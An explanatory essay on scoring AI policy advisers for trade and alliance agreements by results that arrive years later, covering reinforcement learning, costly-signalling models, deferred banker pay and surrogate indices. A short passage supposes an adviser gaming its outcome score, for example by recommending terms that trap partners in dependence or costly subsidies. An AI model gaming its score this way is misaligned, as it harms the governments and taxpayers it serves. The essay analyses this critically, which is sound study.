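# Rewarding AI policy advisers for results that arrive years later

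## How an adviser is scored on results that arrive years later

A lagged outcome reward is a score used to train or evaluate an adviser, based on a result observed long after the advice. The adviser here is an AI system that recommends policy to a government, such as the terms of an alliance or a trade agreement. The result might be whether the agreement is still in force eight years later. The lag is the time between the advice and its score. The counterparty is the state or other actor that the government deals with, and it may know how the government scores its adviser.

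The idea comes from a common problem in foreign policy. A treaty can seem successful when it is signed but be ignored five years later, so a ministry that grades advice early may grade it wrongly. AI developers mostly train models on scores that arrive within seconds or hours. A lagged outcome reward uses the same method, but the score arrives years later.

### How a reward changes an adviser

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of worked examples. The system takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then makes actions with high rewards more likely. For a language model that advises a ministry, the action is a recommendation, and the model starts with some probability of making each possible recommendation.

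Suppose the model recommends phasing out a tariff over ten years, and a score comes back. One of the simplest algorithms, known as REINFORCE, makes this adjustment:

change in parameters = learning rate × (score − baseline) × direction that makes this recommendation more likely

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. The learning rate is a small constant that keeps any single score from changing the parameters too much, and the baseline is the average score the developer expects. If six agreements in ten usually succeed, the baseline is 0.6. A success, scored 1, then pushes the model towards its recommendation with strength 0.4, and a failure, scored 0, pushes it away with strength 0.6. The algorithm receives only the score, so an agreement that survived through luck produces the same push as one that survived through good drafting.

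Textbook reinforcement learning also discounts late rewards, multiplying each by a factor below 1 for every period of delay. With a factor of 0.95 a year, a score of 1 that arrives after eight years counts for about 0.66. If every score has the same lag, discounting shrinks them all by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking of recommendations. Discounting matters when a ministry mixes late scores with early ones, because the early ones then count for more.

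A ministry can also use a late result without training the model, by adding it to a performance record and using that record to decide whether to keep the model, restrict it to minor matters or replace it. This is closer to how governments treat ambassadors. The ministry needs only the model's average score, which it can compare with a rival's or with a minimum standard, whereas training has to turn each score into changes across a very large number of parameters. Keeping or dropping a model also optimizes less strongly for the score. Picking the best of four models means choosing among four patterns of advice, while a training run can make thousands of small adjustments, each in whatever direction raised the score. A ministry that keeps replacing low scorers is still selecting for the score, though.

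The lag complicates both uses, because the model that gave the advice will probably have left service before its results come in. The US State Department deployed its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. With a lag of eight years, the first scores for that year's answers would arrive in 2032. The department already plans to move from standalone tools to systems that coordinate several specialised AI agents, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The scores would come too late to help it decide whether to keep the 2024 model. A developer could still store each recommendation, wait for its result and use the pair to train a successor. But the successor would learn only about the terms its predecessor recommended, because any different terms it would have proposed were never tried and scored.

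### Ten agreements a year

For example, a ministry's AI adviser might recommend terms for ten trade agreements a year. Each agreement scores 1 if, eight years later, it is in force and trade under it exceeds a preset level, and 0 otherwise. The partner governments know this scoring rule.

Agreements from the first year are scored in the ninth. By the end of the eighth year, the adviser has recommended terms for 80 agreements and the ministry has seen no scores. From the ninth year on, ten scores arrive each year for advice given eight years earlier, and about 80 agreements are always awaiting scores.

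The rule needs both conditions. Without the trade level, an unused agreement would score 1 as long as nobody cancelled it. Without the requirement that the agreement be in force, the adviser would earn credit for trade that continued after the partner had withdrawn. The rule also ignores differences of degree. An agreement whose trade falls one per cent short of the level gets the same 0 as one that the partner renounced in its second year, and trade at five times the level earns no more than trade just above it. The ministry could use a graded score instead, which would carry more information but give it more to argue about when setting the scale.

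### Credit assignment, proxies and Goodhart's law

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. For example, an adviser might recommend granting an ally basing rights in year one, an arms sale in year three, and restraint after a border incident in year five. In year eight the ally honours its promise to send troops. The arms sale may have secured that loyalty, and the restraint may have nearly lost it, yet a single score of 1 rewards all three recommendations. The same problem arises within a single document. If the adviser proposes thirty clauses and ministers rewrite four of them, the score for the agreement covers all thirty, including those that made no difference and the four the adviser didn't write.

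Game-playing programs face this problem too, since a win may come two hundred moves after the move that decided it. They overcome it by playing enough games that a bad move measurably lowers their rate of winning. Chen, in *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour*, an early newspaper report on Chinese prototypes for AI in diplomacy, compared diplomacy to a strategic board game, in which a system can study past play, learn from defeats and play repeatedly against itself. But a ministry cannot replay an alliance, so an AI adviser cannot learn from repeated play in the same way unless a simulation can stand in for the world.

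A proxy is a measurable quantity that a ministry scores in place of what it wants. A government that gives a neighbour aid to win its goodwill might count how often the neighbour votes with it at the United Nations. Votes are public, and goodwill probably raises the count, but so might pressure from a third country or a run of resolutions on which the two happened to agree anyway. The score in the ten-agreements example is also a proxy, because the ministry wants agreements that leave its country better off but measures survival and trade. Even after the eight-year wait, an agreement could pass on both counts while ruining an industry that the government had meant to protect.

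Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems aim at it. For example, a ministry might reward its AI adviser for the number of agreements signed each year. Before anyone aimed at that number, more agreements usually went with more cooperation. Under the reward, training favours vague terms that any partner will sign, so the number rises while cooperation stays the same. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having any notion of cheating, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score.

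Late results are vulnerable to the same drift. An agreement that requires almost nothing of a partner is more likely to stay in force because the partner has little reason to leave. The trade level is meant to exclude such agreements, but it will fail to do so wherever trade would have passed that level without an agreement.

### What AI does in foreign ministries now

Some officials already use AI for work close to the adviser's in the example. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told reporters on 27 November 2026 that negotiators can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully. He added that people must always check the output, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026).

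More often the work is reading documents. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Foreign Office, said at a panel in Delhi that much of diplomacy now consists of digging through documents to understand other countries' positions, and that his office builds tools to support negotiations (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy*, 2026). One German product, NegotiateCOP, searches thousands of submissions to the UN climate talks, compares countries' positions and picks out their "red lines" (BMZ Digital.Global, *Small delegations, big impact*). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, assembled his own assistant and described using it for analysis and for drafting briefs and speeches (*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, 2026).

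The US State Department's chatbot, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. Some American diplomats use AI for more than summaries. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) reports that one officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, synthesise diplomatic cables and draft strategic recommendations, which cut several days of work to an afternoon. It also notes that the tools diplomats are building for themselves "are not for high-stakes use". Britain sets a stricter limit. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that staff routinely use AI for administration, research and standard templates, but that the tools "are not used to draft policy advice" (*Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

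The adviser in the example goes beyond most current practice, mainly because its recommendations set the terms of real agreements year after year. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) calls a world in which AI models guide national strategy "a radical future" and explores it through informal experiments with three commercial chatbots.

Where these ministries publish a measure of success, it is one they can collect quickly. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that put $18.2 million into the department's AI programme, says users report saving two hours a week on average and 96% would recommend the tool to a colleague. The German team planned to develop NegotiateCOP further based on user feedback. These are reasonable measures for a drafting aid, but they are only proxies, since a diplomat can be delighted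 with a brief that leads to a bad treaty. User ratings could also be far more numerous. If every StateChat user rated one answer, the department would have over 62,000 scores, compared with ten a year in the example.

None of these officials and writers describes a government or laboratory that trains an adviser on results that arrive years later. The closest example is *Negot[AI]tor*, a negotiation tool still in testing at the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a US body that collects diplomats' oral histories. The tool suggests strategies by drawing on those interviews and the State Department's published historical records, so its material includes how past negotiations turned out, sometimes decades later. But ADST presents it as a way to connect historical lessons to current problems and does not mention scoring the tool's own advice.

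At the launch of MOVE 37, a Harvard project on AI in negotiation, the research fellow Charlie Posniak named three technical challenges in building more ambitious tools. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises them as representing strategic interactions that change over time, handling deliberate misrepresentation by the parties, and defining success when many parties share an outcome. A lagged outcome reward stipulates a definition of success, such as "in force, with trade above this level", and a party can then try to misrepresent whether that definition has been met.

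### Where the positions part

There are three competing positions on how to score such an adviser. The first is to wait for the late result. Its supporters argue that an insincere partner would have to give up too much to imitate years of kept commitments. The second is to score early indicators that predict the late outcome, called surrogates, such as first-year trade or the accuracy of short-term forecasts. The third is process review, in which people or other models score the reasoning and content of the advice before anyone knows its result. Supporters of the three disagree about faking (whether a partner who knows the rule can score well without being a good partner) and scarcity (how much anyone can learn from ten scores a year). They also disagree about confounding, because a recession, a war or a change of government during the eight years can raise or lower trade, and a ministry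 may wrongly attribute the change to the adviser. Finally, they disagree about slow correction, because an adviser with a bad habit could shape 80 agreements before the first score comes in.

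## The case for waiting for the result

The main argument for a lagged outcome reward is that it makes good behavior harder to fake. A partner government that knows how a ministry trains its adviser has a reason to look better than it is. If the ministry scores an agreement after eight years instead of one, the partner has to keep up the pretense for eight years, and at some point the better treatment it earns is no longer worth the effort. This argument relies on the economics of costly signals, which are actions that a sincere actor can sustain but an insincere one finds too burdensome to imitate.

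### Signals that are expensive to imitate

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) set out the standard theory. An employer learns how productive an applicant is only some time after hiring. Spence divided what the employer can see beforehand into indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot change, and signals, such as education, which the applicant can change at a cost. He took both terms from a book on international relations by Robert Jervis.

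In Spence's worked example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Studying enough to earn the higher wage leaves a less productive applicant with 2 − y*, which is worse than the 1 they would get without studying if y* is above 1. It leaves a more productive applicant with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though studying makes nobody in the example more productive.

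The sorting works only if education is harder for some applicants than for others. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't benefit the employer, and it makes the more productive applicants study more. Similarly, once a ministry's lag is long enough to deter imitators, extending it only makes sincere partners wait longer for better terms.

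Spence assumed that job applicants are numerous and look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Because states are few and deal with each other for decades, a partner that fakes cooperation may also lose the trust of other governments. It therefore has more to lose by faking than his theory alone would suggest.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea of costly signals to states. A leader can sink costs by spending in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he or she backs down, usually the anger of voters who heard the promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although being able to do so raises the risk of war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying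 hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not always hold in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, gives one possible reason. Mobilising troops costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. When Slantchev modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible again. So an expensive signal can be a bluff if the spending also buys the bluffer something useful.

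Keeping a commitment for years is closer to instalment costs, a type that Quek (2020) added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, than to either of Fearon's types. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future however the other side responds. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimated the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year.

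The weakness of instalments is that the sender may stop paying. Anyone who judges the signal when the sender announces it has to guess whether the payments will continue, but a ministry that waits eight years can see whether the partner paid or stopped. Waiting therefore turns instalment costs into sunk costs before anyone assigns a score.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Signals using sunk costs, tied hands or instalments were more credible than a free signal only when the cost was high. A cost that the sender pays in advance and can recover by keeping its word raised credibility even when it was low. These experiments measured what observers believed, so they don't show that the senders of expensive signals are sincere.

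### How long a partner can afford to pretend

Suppose an insincere partner pays c for each year in which it imitates a good one. After T years the agreement scores as a success, training makes the adviser more likely to recommend generous terms for that partner, and the partner gains better treatment worth B. The partner discounts later costs and gains by a factor δ a year. Its costs begin at once, so in present value they come to

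c + cδ + cδ² + … + cδ^(T−1) = c(1−δ^T)/(1−δ)

The better treatment arrives only in year T and is worth δ^T·B today. Faking pays only if

δ^T·B > c(1−δ^T)/(1−δ)

The table uses c = 2 and B = 20, for a patient partner (δ = 0.9) and an impatient one (δ = 0.7).

| Lag in years | Gain, δ = 0.9 | Cost, δ = 0.9 | Gain, δ = 0.7 | Cost, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
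| 4 | 13.1 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

Faking stops being worthwhile once the wait reaches seven years for the patient partner and four for the impatient one. With a one-year lag, the patient partner spends 2 to gain 18. Each extra year of waiting raises the cost and reduces the present value of the gain, so a fairly short extension can make a large difference. A government that expects to lose the next election probably resembles the impatient partner. A ruling party that plans in decades may be more patient than either. At δ = 0.95, faking stops being worthwhile only at eight years, when the gain is 13.3 and the cost is 13.5.

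These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to B, the value of the better treatment. If B were more than about 26.5, the patient partner would gain from faking even with an eight-year lag. There are reasons to expect a smaller B. In the example of ten agreements a year, one faked success is only one of ten scores and moves the adviser's parameters only slightly. Training may also make the adviser more generous to similar countries, which would share the benefit without having contributed to it. A partner with several agreements could capture more of the benefit, but it would have to keep all of them going.

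The wait must also be short enough that sincere partners still gain by cooperating, as in Spence's example. Suppose a sincere partner loses only 0.5 a year by cooperating, because its own exporters gain from the agreement. With δ = 0.9, the later reward makes up for that loss if the lag is no longer than 15 years. Lags of seven to 15 years would then separate the two kinds of partner. A partner that gains from the agreement every year, even without better treatment later, would keep to it however long the lag.

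The deterrent is strongest on the day of signing. If a government signs in good faith and a hostile successor takes office two years later, only six years remain before scoring, and the table shows that a patient partner would find six years of pretence worthwhile. The successor would pretend to act in good faith until the eighth year, and the adviser would learn from a success that was about to end. The ministry could make this harder by keeping the scoring date secret or by rescoring old agreements in later years.

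### Pretended cooperation is still cooperation

The other argument for waiting applies even when an insincere partner isn't deterred. Goodhart's law is less of a problem when the only way to raise the measure is to supply what the ministry wants. If the partner has to trade above the preset level for all eight years to earn its score of 1, the ministry's country gets eight years of trade. A partner that games a first-year indicator, for example by bringing forward orders it would have placed later, supplies a year of trade at most.

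The adviser still learns the wrong lesson, and may recommend giving the partner too much in the next round. So the ministry's overall result depends on how much the partner can take after the score is given. If cooperation is worth 3 a year to the ministry's country, eight years are worth 24, ignoring discounting. A loss of 10 from a betrayal in the ninth year leaves the country 14 ahead, while a loss of 40 leaves it 16 behind. The argument is therefore fairly strong for trade in goods that other countries also sell, but much weaker if eight reliable years persuade a government to depend on the partner for gas or defence.

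### Where the model fails

A partner that wants one large concession has no reason to fake anything. It can sign the agreement, receive a transfer of military technology, and leave. The agreement will correctly score 0 in the eighth year, but the partner already has what it wanted and does not care what the adviser learns. In the model, B is worth nothing to such a partner, so no lag will deter it.

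The ministry can reduce this loss by limiting how far it acts on any single recommendation. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) modelled a decision-maker whose adviser reports honestly with a known probability and might otherwise report anything. An adviser that a partner has misled through its training would be one such case. They proved that the best protection against the worst case is to accept reports within a trusted range and treat any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. For example, if the adviser puts the chance that a partner will stay at 97% and the trusted range ends at 80%, the ministry acts as if the adviser had reported 80% and offers a smaller concession. This works only if the ministry can vary the size of the concession. For a yes-or-no choice by a decision-maker with no information of its own, Dworczak and Smolin found that the best rule is generally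 to trust the adviser completely or ignore it.

The case for waiting also fails if what the ministry measures is easy for a partner to keep up. With c = 0.2 instead of 2, the patient partner gains by faking at every lag up to 22 years. A score based only on whether a treaty is still in force might have a c this low. Adding the trade level to the score raises c, by an amount that depends on how much a partner must give up to sustain real trade and alliances.

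The model also doesn't cover an adviser that games its own score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied objectives that score a system only on outcomes. They proved that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with such a fixed objective will do worse than one that acts with no information, unless its designers specify what they want in prohibitive detail. "In force, with trade above this level" contains very little detail. A capable adviser could satisfy it by recommending terms that leave the partner too dependent to withdraw, or subsidies that keep trade up at the taxpayer's expense. Making imitation harder for the counterparty does not prevent this.

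It is less clear how much this should worry a ministry today. The proof assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan, and an adviser that learns from ten late scores a year is far less competent than that. The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, whereas in practice similar outcomes tend to be about equally good. Marklund and colleagues also found that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

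A ministry can also protect itself against partners that leave early by granting a concession in yearly instalments and stopping if the partner withdraws. Banks pay bonuses in a similar way.

### Deferred pay for bankers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks paid bonuses on short-term profits, and losses from the same decisions could appear after the banker had been paid. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, lists such pay among the causes of the crisis. Regulators responded by making banks defer part of each bonus for several years. During that time the bank can reduce the award (malus), and it can also make the banker return money already paid (clawback). The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025), its guidance to banks, justifies both on the grounds that misconduct and failures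 of risk management "can take years to come to light".

Britain's first rules on deferring pay required a delay of three years. A parliamentary commission then recommended deferring a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, and in 2015 the regulator set a minimum of seven years for senior managers. It reasoned that a business cycle lasts about five to seven years and that risky decisions take about as long to go wrong.

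The current rules date from 16 October 2025 and cut the minimum deferral period to four years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025) requires banks, other than small ones, to defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. On a bonus of £1 million, the bank must hold back at least £468,000 and can release no more than a quarter of it each year. Under the old rules it had to hold back £600,000, and the highest-paid senior managers waited three years for the first instalment. Bonuses are subject to clawback for at least seven years from the award, and a bank can extend this to ten for a senior manager if an investigation is under way. Staff who earn no more than £660,000 in total, with no more than 33% of that as variable pay, are exempt from the deferral rules and the seven-year clawback.

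The regulator based the four-year minimum partly on its own data about when banks discover bad decisions. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), which announced the final policy, banks discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years of the decision but fewer than half within three. A ministry could likewise choose its lag from records of when past agreements failed. The 70% is probably too high, though, because the data cannot include failures that nobody has discovered yet.

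Long deferral also had drawbacks. Banks complained that the seven-year rule made it hard to recruit, and the regulator wanted British rules to be closer to those abroad. The 2024 consultation paper also reports that longer deferral may have led banks to work around the rule by raising total pay and shifting more of it into salaries, which they cannot later reduce or recover. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says that the shorter deferral under the new rules should help to reverse this shift. An AI developer might similarly give more weight to user ratings because the late scores take so long to arrive.

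It is uncertain whether any of this made bankers more careful. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied pay at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019 and found that the bonus cap, a separate rule that limited bonuses relative to salaries, moved pay from bonuses into salaries without slowing the growth of total pay. In a 2022 blog post about the work, they wrote that evidence on how pay rules affect behaviour was "still limited" ten years after the rules were introduced.

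Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), cited in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, report the most favourable finding, that banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after Britain introduced its pay code in 2010. But the code arrived soon after the crisis, when banks had other reasons to be cautious, and Yerramilli (2025) noted "confounding effects" around it in slides for a conference on bank research. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on the repeal of the bonus cap, reports no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk.

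Banks seldom applied the penalties to the people in charge, which may be one reason for a weak effect. The regulator's staff looked at risk events after which banks had used malus against some employees. In 80% of them, no senior manager lost pay. The bank had acted on the late result but hadn't traced responsibility up the management chain. Waiting longer would not have solved this credit assignment problem. Since October 2025, banks have had to consider reducing the pay of managers who could reasonably be held responsible.

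The precedent is also an imperfect guide to training an AI system, because deferred pay is meant to influence people before the final amount is settled. A banker who knows that the bank can take back a bonus in 2030 has a reason to be careful in 2026. In the training method described earlier, a score changes the model only when it arrives, so an adviser scored eight years later has no reason to be careful in the meantime unless it already takes its future scores into account. The partner government, like the banker, can consider later consequences from the day it signs.

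## The case for scoring early indicators and short-dated forecasts

The argument against waiting is that signs of an agreement's fate often appear well before its eighth year. A partner may miss a deadline for cutting tariffs before it leaves, and trade that will last may already be growing. If past agreements show how such signs relate to survival, a ministry can score its adviser after one year instead of eight. One method is to predict the late result from early measurements of the agreement. Another is to have the adviser forecast events only days or weeks away and score the forecasts for accuracy.

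### Predicting the late result

Medical researchers often face the same delay. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers use an early measurement, such as tumour size, as a surrogate.

A single surrogate seldom captures everything that matters, and with several it is unclear how much weight each deserves. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, let past cases set the weights. Their surrogate index is the average late outcome among past cases that had the same early measurements:

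index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated from past cases

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of surrogates, and X is whatever was known about the case beforehand, such as the size of the partner's economy. E means the average.

The method has three stages, as Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain. A researcher fits a model that predicts the late outcome from the surrogates in past cases. The researcher then applies the model to new cases, whose late outcomes nobody knows yet, and compares the average prediction for cases with and without the treatment:

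effect on the late outcome = average index with the treatment − average index without it

For example, a ministry might study 200 past trade agreements and find that the chance of success after eight years is

index = 0.35 + 0.05 × (first-year trade growth ÷ 10%) + 0.20 × (1 if the partner passed the implementing law within a year, otherwise 0)

An agreement with 20% growth and a law in place has an index of 0.65. If the ministry uses the index as the score and the baseline is 0.6, training after one year reinforces the adviser's recommendation with a strength of 0.05, much less than the late score would after eight years.

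The ministry can also compare two sets of terms by assigning them to partners at random. Suppose the new terms raise average first-year growth by 20 percentage points and the share of partners that pass the law by 30 points. The estimated effect on success is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

This estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- **Treatment is as good as random.** Among partners with the same known characteristics, those that received the new terms would otherwise have done no better or worse than the rest.
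- **The treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates.** If the new terms also offend a powerful farm lobby, and this shows in neither first-year trade nor the law, the assumption fails. The technical name for it is surrogacy.
- **The surrogates predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of cases.** Twenty per cent growth must mean the same for a new agreement as it did for the old ones. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

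A ministry can make the first assumption hold by choosing terms at random, if its partners will accept that. The other two are harder to check. Athey and colleagues proved that the data the method uses cannot reveal a failure of the assumptions, because no case records both the treatment and the late outcome. The only real test is to wait for the late outcome and compare it with the method's estimate.

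### Tests against real late results

Athey and colleagues ran such a test on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late Riverside results and tried to recover this figure from the early ones, using an index built from 13,725 people in three other counties. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter.

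| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Effect estimated from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated an effect of 6.1 points, which was close to the true figure and available seven and a half years sooner. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded. The index corrected for this because it reflected results from the other counties, where early jobs had not always lasted either.

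The estimate depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range runs from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4. When Athey and colleagues used the late results to check the assumptions, surrogacy passed at six quarters but comparability failed, because people in Riverside went on to work about one point less than similar people elsewhere. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when one subtracts the control group's average from the programme group's. It would not cancel out if it depended on how people had achieved their early results.

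The Californian test was also easier than a ministry's task would be. Its late outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. There is no such overlap between an agreement's first-year trade and whether it is in force in its eighth year. A ministry would also be fitting its index to a few hundred agreements, compared with 13,725 people in the Californian test.

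Bernard and colleagues tested the method more widely, on nine randomised trials in poorer countries with outcomes five to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, however they built it. They attribute this partly to missing surrogates, meaning benefits that reached people through unmeasured routes. The error seemed smaller for simpler treatments, and the evidence on whether it grows with the delay was inconclusive. Models that predicted the late outcome more accurately in past cases did not give noticeably less biased estimates of a treatment's effect.

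In return, the estimates were more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the actual late outcomes. That is about the gain expected from 3.7 times as many cases. The index leaves out variation in the late outcome that is unrelated to the treatment, such as the effect of a recession in the sixth year. Bernard and colleagues suggest that even researchers who have the late outcomes might prefer the index, depending on how much bias they would accept for less noise.

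A consistent underestimate may do little harm if the ministry only wants to know which terms are better. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) proved in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* that a decision-maker using the index will still choose the best action as long as the index ranks the actions correctly. They tried this at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper gave 806 subscribers, chosen partly at random, eight weeks at $4.99 a week instead of $6.93. The surrogates were each subscriber's payments and reading over six months.

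After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could compare the rule they had learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue. The index rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so there was no clear difference between them. The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts.

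Using an index built on the first month alone also did no better than offering no discounts. The discount was still running, so nobody could see who would stay at full price. A ministry would have the same problem if it measured trade while a temporary subsidy or tariff holiday was still in force. It would have to wait until the subsidy or holiday ended, which could take several years.

### Updating the score as evidence arrives

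A ministry need not choose between a score in the first year and one in the eighth. It can give each agreement a provisional score and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose 60% of past agreements succeeded. Of those that succeeded, 80% had an implementing law within a year, compared with 30% of those that failed. If a new partner passes the law, Bayes' rule raises the chance of success from 60% to

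0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

In the third year the partner misses a scheduled tariff cut. If 10% of the successful agreements and 50% of the failed ones had a missed cut, regardless of whether the law had passed on time, the chance of success falls to 44%. The provisional score becomes 1 or 0 in the eighth year, when the result is known.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, built a system of this kind for Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would return to over the following 60 days. A new podcast has no 60-day record, so the system starts with an estimate based on how listeners return to podcasts in general, then updates it daily as listeners come back or stay away. To choose a recommendation, it draws one plausible value for each podcast, given the current estimate and its uncertainty, and picks the podcast with the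 highest value. Podcasts with uncertain prospects therefore still get some trials.

Zhang and colleagues measured performance by regret, the total loss compared with always making the best choice. In the simplest version of their model, early evidence multiplies the upper limit on regret by e^(−V), where V measures how much the evidence reduces uncertainty about an option's true average reward. A V of 0.7 roughly halves the limit. If early evidence is useless, V is zero and the system does no better than one that waits for the final results.

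In simulations with real listening data from 200 podcasts, a system that scored only whether listeners returned the next day never learned to choose well. One that waited for full results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The updating system did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that knew every result immediately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one podcast a day with a new one, the waiting system no longer caught up, because podcasts were gone by the time it had learned about them. A ministry's position is closer to this second simulation, since its partners' governments and its own AI models will change several times in eight years.

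Spotify then ran a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users, comparing daily updating with a system that learned only from completed 60-day records. Neither version deliberately recommended podcasts whose appeal was uncertain. Daily updating raised 60-day listening per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released podcasts and by just over 10% across all podcasts.

These gains depended on the starting belief, which Zhang and colleagues had fitted to complete records of earlier podcasts. In simulations with an uninformative starting belief, the updating system did about as badly as the one that waited. A ministry could fit its own starting belief to decades of treaties that human diplomats negotiated, but it would be assuming that early signs mean the same thing under an AI adviser.

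### When the indicator improves and the result gets worse

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome that the surrogate stands for. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that US regulators approved because they improved a surrogate. Jardiance lowered blood glucose, and a later study found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients and the manufacturer withdrew it. Aducanumab is not a full case of the paradox, which requires harm.

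A trade agreement could produce the full paradox. Under a ministry's ordinary terms, half of all agreements have a strong first year, and 80% of those succeed, compared with 40% of agreements with a weak first year. The adviser then finds new terms that subsidise the partner's first orders, and 90% of agreements under these terms have a strong first year.

| | Ordinary terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
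| Agreements with a strong first year | 50% | 90% |
| Success after a strong first year | 80% | 50% |
| Success after a weak first year | 40% | 40% |
| Success predicted by the index | 60% | 76% |
| Actual success | 60% | 49% |

The index rises by 16 points while the success rate falls by 11. Many of the extra strong first years come from partners that were buying only because of the subsidy, and their agreements are no more likely to last than before. That alone would reduce success after a strong first year to about 62% and leave the overall rate at 60%. The rest of the fall comes from harm that first-year trade doesn't reflect, such as a quarrel when the subsidy ends. Even under the new terms, agreements with a strong first year succeed more often than those with a weak one, so a ministry that checked only whether strong first years still went with success would find nothing wrong.

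Athey and colleagues give a milder example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, so clicks would overestimate the sales from a misleading advertisement. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, makes this error less likely. A ministry could similarly combine first-year trade with new investment and the number of firms trading, although each extra surrogate requires more past agreements to estimate its weight.

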